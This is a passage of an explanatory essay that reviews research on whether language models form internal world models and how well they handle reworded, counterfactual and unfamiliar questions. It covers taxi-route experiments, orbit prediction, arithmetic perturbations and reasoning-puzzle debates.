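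All the models produced legal turns nearly 100% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths also found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. But on the stricter test, that model scored only 0.10 out of 1, and the model trained on random walks scored 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues then had the random-walk model generate 6,400 routes and tried to draw a street map on which all of them would be possible. They used real streets wherever they could, but the map still included streets labeled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one.

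The models trained on efficient routes handled detours worse. When the researchers replaced 10% of turns with random legal ones, the shortest-path model completed 8% of its routes legally, while the random-walk model completed 100%.

The stricter test also exposed problems in language models. In 2024, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other.

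### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. The model's activations contained a separate pattern for each intersection, and the researchers could use these patterns to identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

The model also used these patterns. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the pattern for the taxi's actual position with the pattern for a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of cases, the model chose the move from the new intersection to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

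To look for streets in the model, the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the model a direction and recorded which other pattern grew the most. For 76.6% of the streets tested, it was the pattern for the correct next intersection. They also found an internal representation of the destination's direction. When they removed it, the model still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

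The impossible map came from a model that had a good internal map of the streets but lost track of which intersection it was at. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a few hundred dimensions. Training routes started a median of 9 moves from their destination, but routes in the mapping test started a median of 32 moves away. Late in a long route, with the destination still far off, the signal for the true intersection weakened and another intersection's pattern could outweigh it.

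Beckmann and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the correct pattern after every move. The share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a severe detour test that forced the model to take the least likely legal turn up to three quarters of the time, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour routes still failed, so keeping track of position more reliably solves only part of the problem.

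They found no such map in the models trained on shorter routes:

| | Shortest paths | Varied shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections reliably identified from activations | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where changing the position usually worked | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets recovered by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Long routes without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
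| Success on the severe detour test | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Vafa and colleagues were wrong about the random-walk model's map but right that models can give excellent directions without an accurate map. The networks in the last two columns are the same size, but the random-walk model trained on almost three times as many tokens, which may explain some of the difference. The kind of route probably matters more. A model can predict an efficient route fairly well by continuing toward the destination, whereas a random walk reaches each corner from every direction and leaves it by every street.

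### Predicting orbits without gravity

Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton explained these orbits with a law of gravity that also covers falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would make the same advance. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun, turned the positions into 20 billion tokens and trained a model with 109 million weights to predict the next token. The model predicted the positions of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly.

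They then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that already uses Newton's law:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's predictions were poor even for our own solar system. For a larger test, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. It found a different wrong law for each of five groups of solar systems. One was

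force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

which doesn't include distance at all, and neither do two of the others. When the researchers gave another model the true positions, speeds and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

A program that has to fit a formula to bad predictions will return something strange, and the details may change with each sample, so the formulas don't mean that the model had five theories of gravity. The model also had little chance to learn the planets' masses, because a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, though this doesn't explain why distance was missing. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) also argues that training a model further to test it can damage the physics it has already learned.

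Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, two neighboring bins were as unrelated to the model as two at opposite ends of the solar system. The model had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly, so it couldn't measure distances accurately enough to calculate gravity.

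Liu and colleagues therefore gave a model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added during training so that it would learn to cope with its own small errors. When this model could use 100 past positions, probes found the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When it could use only two, the result was reversed. This makes sense because the next position is approximately

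next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, but a model given only two needs the acceleration, which gravity determines.

The model given more positions also made more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for the argument that better prediction leads to deeper understanding. Training for accuracy favored Kepler's description over Newton's explanation, and the researchers obtained the explanation only by restricting which positions the model had access to. However, their evidence comes only from probes, as they didn't change the model's internal representation of the force to see whether its predictions followed. All their planets also orbited the same sun.

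### Data, training, tests and standards

The type of training data makes the clearest difference in the taxi and Othello experiments. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found that Othello-GPT passed their tests when trained on random games but failed when trained on championship games, even though both versions scored well on the usual tests. Good players, like efficient drivers, leave most of the possibilities unexplored. Web text may cover more of them, since it describes the same things from many points of view and includes people's mistakes. But people write much less about unusual situations, so a model's picture of those situations is likely to be less accurate.

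The design of the network and its training task also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to taxi models helped a lot, while widening each layer hardly helped. Beckmann and colleagues found that a deep, narrow network with 88 million weights succeeded on 77.5% of severe detours, compared with 63.1% for a wide one with 1.5 billion. Both had learned accurate maps, but the smaller network lost track of its position less often. Training it to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token raised the share of streets that a probe could recover from 81.9% to 94.8%, but raised success on detours by only one percentage point.

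Some of the disagreement comes from what the tests measure. In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model applies what it has learned to a new task, rather than whether a probe can find the information. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa explaining that Kepler and Newton did equally well on one task, but Newton's ideas also worked on new ones. When the researchers retrained Othello models to reconstruct the board, the boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones, so the models had recovered enough of the board for their original task.

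Beckmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in the taxi model, which stored intersections with the same legal moves close together. They point out that if the model confuses two such intersections, its next move will probably still be legal. Next-token training encourages this arrangement because two situations that allow the same next moves are, for the moment, almost the same prediction problem. Distinguishing between them lowers the loss only if their differences affect later tokens.

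This fits the view that models are collections of partial rules, or "bags of heuristics". Vafa and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found such collections in Othello-GPT and in language models doing arithmetic. Each rule covers only some cases, such as sums in a certain range, and the model combines the rules that apply. The interventions on Othello-GPT are compatible with this view, because many small rules could maintain an accurate representation of the board and many others could compute legal moves from it.

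Whether a collection of partial rules counts as a correct model depends on how well the rules cover the cases that matter. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds, neither its estimate of the sum nor the final digit is enough alone, but if the estimate is off by less than five, only one number within that range has the right final digit, so the two together always give the correct sum. The rules the orbit model learned predicted a planet's next position just as reliably but were little use for calculating the force on it.

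## What do failures on reworded and unfamiliar questions show?

A model with a collection of partial rules can answer ordinary questions correctly but fail when a question changes slightly. Researchers can test for this without looking inside the model by taking a problem it solves, changing something that doesn't affect the structure of the solution, and asking again. Someone who understands the problem should still get it right, but someone who remembers the answer or has matched the wording to a familiar method may not.

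Here is a school arithmetic problem in three versions:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many is that altogether? | 190 |
| New numbers | Oliver picks 31 kiwis on Friday, 47 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many is that altogether? | 140 |
| Irrelevant sentence | The original problem, with the added remark that five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 |

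OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, answered 185 to a problem like the third one because it subtracted the five small kiwis. But a changed question can be harder than the original, or ambiguous, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding.

### New numbers and irrelevant sentences

The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024). The researchers turned 100 problems from the public GSM8K set into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions that require more steps, and versions with an irrelevant sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models they tested.

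| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The results with new numbers are weak evidence for this, because GPT-4o's score hardly changed and contamination could explain some of the larger drops.

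The researchers were also struck by how much a model's score varied between the 50 sets of problems. But suppose a model has a 79% chance of solving any problem. By luck alone, its scores on sets of 100 problems would have a standard deviation of

√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) = 0.041

or about 4 percentage points. Gemma's scores varied by only 3. The variation therefore adds nothing to what we know from the average, which is that Gemma gets about a fifth of these problems wrong.

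The irrelevant sentence is a more serious problem, because it lowered even o1-preview's score by almost 19 points. Most of the models that the researchers examined further did no better after seeing eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem. The models seemed to use every number in their calculations, even when it was irrelevant. However, school problems rarely contain a useless number, so a human reader might also guess that Oliver isn't supposed to count the small kiwis.

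Current models are much more reliable on altered elementary problems. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 40 groups of questions on arithmetic, sorting and following strict rules, with four versions in each group. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 98.3% chance of getting all four versions right four times in a row.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

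Changing the numbers in a question doesn't change the method needed to answer it. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules, so models had to adapt their method. In one of the 11 tasks, models added two-digit numbers in base nine, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 26 + 35 is 62 in base nine instead of 61. The last digits, 6 and 5, add up to eleven, which is one nine with 2 left over, so the answer ends in 2 and the 1 carries to the next column.

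When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got 98.2% of the sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9. It could mostly follow the instruction, since it named the next number in base 9 correctly 90% of the time. It did better in base 8 (60.2%) and base 16 (74.0%), which programmers use, than in base 9 or base 11 (56.5%). Base 9 is barely harder than base 8, so the difference probably comes from how often each appears in the training text.

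The result for chess was worse. Under the normal rules, GPT-4 was 87.8% accurate at judging whether a series of opening moves was legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing, though it could still say where the pieces stood.

On most tasks, though, models did better than chance under the changed rules, and models that did better on the usual version also tended to do better on the changed one. GPT-4's accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4% after 16 worked examples. Wu and colleagues concluded that the same model can both reason and recite.

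Later models handle unusual bases better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini solved all of a small set of number puzzles, whatever the base. Long calculations are still difficult for small models. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models base-seven multiplications with numbers of up to ten digits. On average, the models failed to solve 40% of the problems in 32 attempts. But long multiplication is hard in any base, so unfamiliarity isn't the only cause of these failures.

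Some questions require a model to reason backward before it can apply a change. Suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and it returned 10 when the input was 3. To say what it would have returned for 5, we must first work out that the hidden number is 7. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini and Alibaba's QwQ were almost perfect at predicting what code would do after a change, but scored below half when they also had to make this kind of inference. James Woodward's account suggests that understanding means being able to say what would have happened if things had been different. If so, this failure is more relevant than an error in base nine.

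*The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. All scored well below the maximum, though they did better on scientific and technical scenarios. These questions have no single right answer, so the scores depend partly on which consequences the test's designers expected.

### When the right answer is an unlikely sentence

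A model trained to predict text might favor likely text even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested this with ciphers that move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so each message has one correct decoding. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed lists of words with 97% accuracy when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

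The choice of cipher also mattered. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence whose letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, a cipher that is common on the web. The sentence was about something not being planned from the beginning. When the letters were shifted 12 places instead, a cipher over a hundred times rarer on the web, GPT-4 decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

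We can think of the model as combining two kinds of evidence:

P(answer | message) ∝ P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first term on the right is how well a possible answer fits the letters, and the second is how common that answer is in text. If the model decodes perfectly, no wrong answer fits, so the second term makes no difference. But if its decoding is unreliable, a wrong answer might seem to fit a tenth as well as the right one and be a hundred times as common. The model will then give the wrong answer ten times the probability of the right one. People do something similar when they read bad handwriting. So if a model does better when the right answer is common, that suggests its method is unreliable, but it may still have a method.

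This fits the results for o1-preview, a model in which reinforcement learning improved the method. McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested it in their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). It did about as well on most of the rare tasks as on the common ones, forming acronyms from the second letter of each word with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it used more tokens to reach unlikely answers.

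A similar effect appears in 2026 models. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol on Dutch puzzles in which one word has to fit several clues, and found that both models and people got familiar answers more easily. This is weaker evidence of a bias than the cipher results, because neither can find a word they don't know.

### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers also trained models on invented facts that always gave a person's name before a description. When they gave the models the description and asked for the name, the models did no better than chance.

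Berglund and colleagues pointed out that models can reverse a fact when it is in their prompt, so the difficulty is in retrieving facts from the weights, not in the simple logic of reversing them. Training a model to predict "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is" doesn't directly train it to produce "Tom Cruise" after his mother's name. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with controlled training data. Models trained on facts in both orders answered forward and reversed questions about equally well. The paper concludes that the models understood the inverse relation and that the order of words in training caused the failures.

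The reversed question also has to be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a fact doesn't always produce a valid question. If we know Ann is a dentist, we can't conclude that "Ann" is the answer to "Who is a dentist?"

The reversal curse still appears in controlled experiments from 2026, but the original examples are now a poor test of current models. So many articles about it mention Tom Cruise's mother that a model has probably seen the fact in both orders. People also store some things in one direction, which is why most of us struggle to recite the alphabet backward.

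### Correct definitions, wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues looked for cases where a model can define a concept but not use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time.

The models did much worse when they had to use the concepts they had just defined. They failed 40% of the time both when producing an example and when editing one. For recognizing examples, the researchers reported a failure rate of 55%, but on a scale where 100% means random guessing between two options, so the models answered about 72% correctly.

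In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognized that the word didn't rhyme. So it had the relevant knowledge but didn't use it when writing the poem.

If understanding a concept requires being able to use it, these failures are evidence that the models lack understanding. As with exam scores, a good definition is weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, if people who can define a concept can usually apply it. That assumption needs testing for each concept, because many people can define the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what they have already spent on it) and still miss an example of it. All seven models are also too old for their failure rates to be a good guide to those of models from late 2026.

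### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has

2^N − 1 moves

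so three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. They also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, and giving them the algorithm didn't help much. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had fundamental limits.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude Opus as a coauthor. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs of people can't cross in a boat that holds three without breaking the rules about who may be left together. Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve these.

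Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room to write their answers. This explains failures on only the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. At about ten tokens per move, ten disks take some 10,000 tokens, well under the limit of 64,000, while 13 disks would take about 82,000. Models could write a program to print the solution for 15 disks when Lawsen asked for one, so they knew the method, but writing a known program is a different task from carrying out thousands of moves. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct.

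*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated the tests to try to settle the matter. Models easily solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of people when a solution existed. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. It asked a small OpenAI model for one move at a time and used voting to catch mistakes. The result suggests that the earlier failures on this puzzle were mostly slips that accumulated over a long task. It isn't evidence that the model could find the strategy, because the researchers supplied it.

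### Elementary questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models can answer easy questions every time. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 groups of four questions, each an original and three variants. More than half use images, including one about how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them. At least three out of four people had solved each original. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model from the first half or middle of 2026 had got wrong, so the scores make models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general.

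Eighteen models answered every question six times. The best five were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to get all four versions of a question right on four tries each, their average fell to 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

If Astra's errors had been random slips, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given it only a 70% chance of getting 16 answers right in a row (0.978^16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions. It had a 97.9% chance of answering a question correctly at least once in four tries and a 97.5% chance of answering it correctly all four times, so it got hardly any questions right on some tries and wrong on others. For the small model GPT-6 Luna, the same figures were 85.4% and 60.9%, so many of its errors were inconsistent.

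Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. The commonest mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. Only 8% of wrong answers came from models treating an altered question as the familiar one, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. (Another language model classified the errors, so these shares are approximate.)

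When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four versions of a question, it usually answered the other three correctly on all six tries. If it lacked the concept, it should usually have failed those too. Different models also tended to fail the same version. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version. Something about that version was probably hard for models to process, even though they could apply the same idea elsewhere.

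### People fail on reworded questions too

People who tried Kelly and colleagues' 136 original questions got 90.8% right, working with pen and paper at their own speed. The best models were more accurate on a single try than a typical person, even though the researchers had removed the questions people found hardest.

People and models did poorly on different kinds of questions. Across the larger initial set of 315 original questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. People did well on counting objects and reading text in images, where models were weakest. But some of their mistakes were very similar. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty, much as a model answers the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked.

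Psychologists have known for decades that a change of subject can make the same logical problem much easier. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is E and 7, but only about one person in ten gets it right. In 1982, Griggs and Cox gave people a problem with the same structure, in which they had to check that everyone drinking beer was old enough. About three quarters of them solved it.

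Few people would conclude that someone who fails the card problem doesn't understand the word "if". They can reason with it, but less reliably when the subject is unfamiliar. The same may be true of a model that adds worse in base nine than in base ten. Wu and colleagues think there is still a difference, because people can usually adapt to new rules given enough time. GPT-4 still failed when it reasoned step by step, but later models that reason for longer have closed much of that gap.

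### Telling a slip from missing understanding

Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps to identify slips. Liu and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion weights solved 8% of three-digit additions in base seven on its first attempt, but 98% within 32 attempts. Each sum has hundreds of possible answers, so lucky guesses can't explain this, and the model could do the calculation, though unreliably. It never solved multiplications of seven or more digits, which is better evidence that it lacked a workable method. Some slips are visible in a single answer. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which models failed to carry out a simple procedure on text, and in 42 of them the model reached the correct result but then gave a different one.

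Repeating a question word for word can miss failures that depend on the wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared repeated and reworded questions on four older or smaller models. On a test of common misconceptions, two answers from Qwen3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same, and 17.2% of the time when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. A model that succeeds with one wording and consistently fails with another has some of the relevant knowledge, but its answers depend on cues that shouldn't matter.

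If a model fails a question because it can't perceive the image well enough, it should succeed when it receives the same information as text. It should still fail when it reasons for longer, because reasoning can't recover a detail the model missed in the image. Kelly and colleagues found this pattern in Gemini 4 Carbon. More reasoning raised its score for consistent success from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

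Flawed tests are common enough that researchers should rule them out before drawing conclusions about a model. Of 251 groups of questions that people could solve, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, faulty variants or grading problems. In the Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna each gave three valid answers that were wrong according to the answer key.

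A model's failure on a valid question is good evidence of missing understanding if it persists across repeated attempts and different wordings, and if the model can read the question and has room to answer. The evidence is stronger if the model succeeds at everything except the step that requires the concept being tested. GPT-4's failure at chess with swapped pieces is close to such a case, because the model knew the new starting position and the usual rules but could hardly combine them. Even then, the conclusion applies only to that concept in that model.
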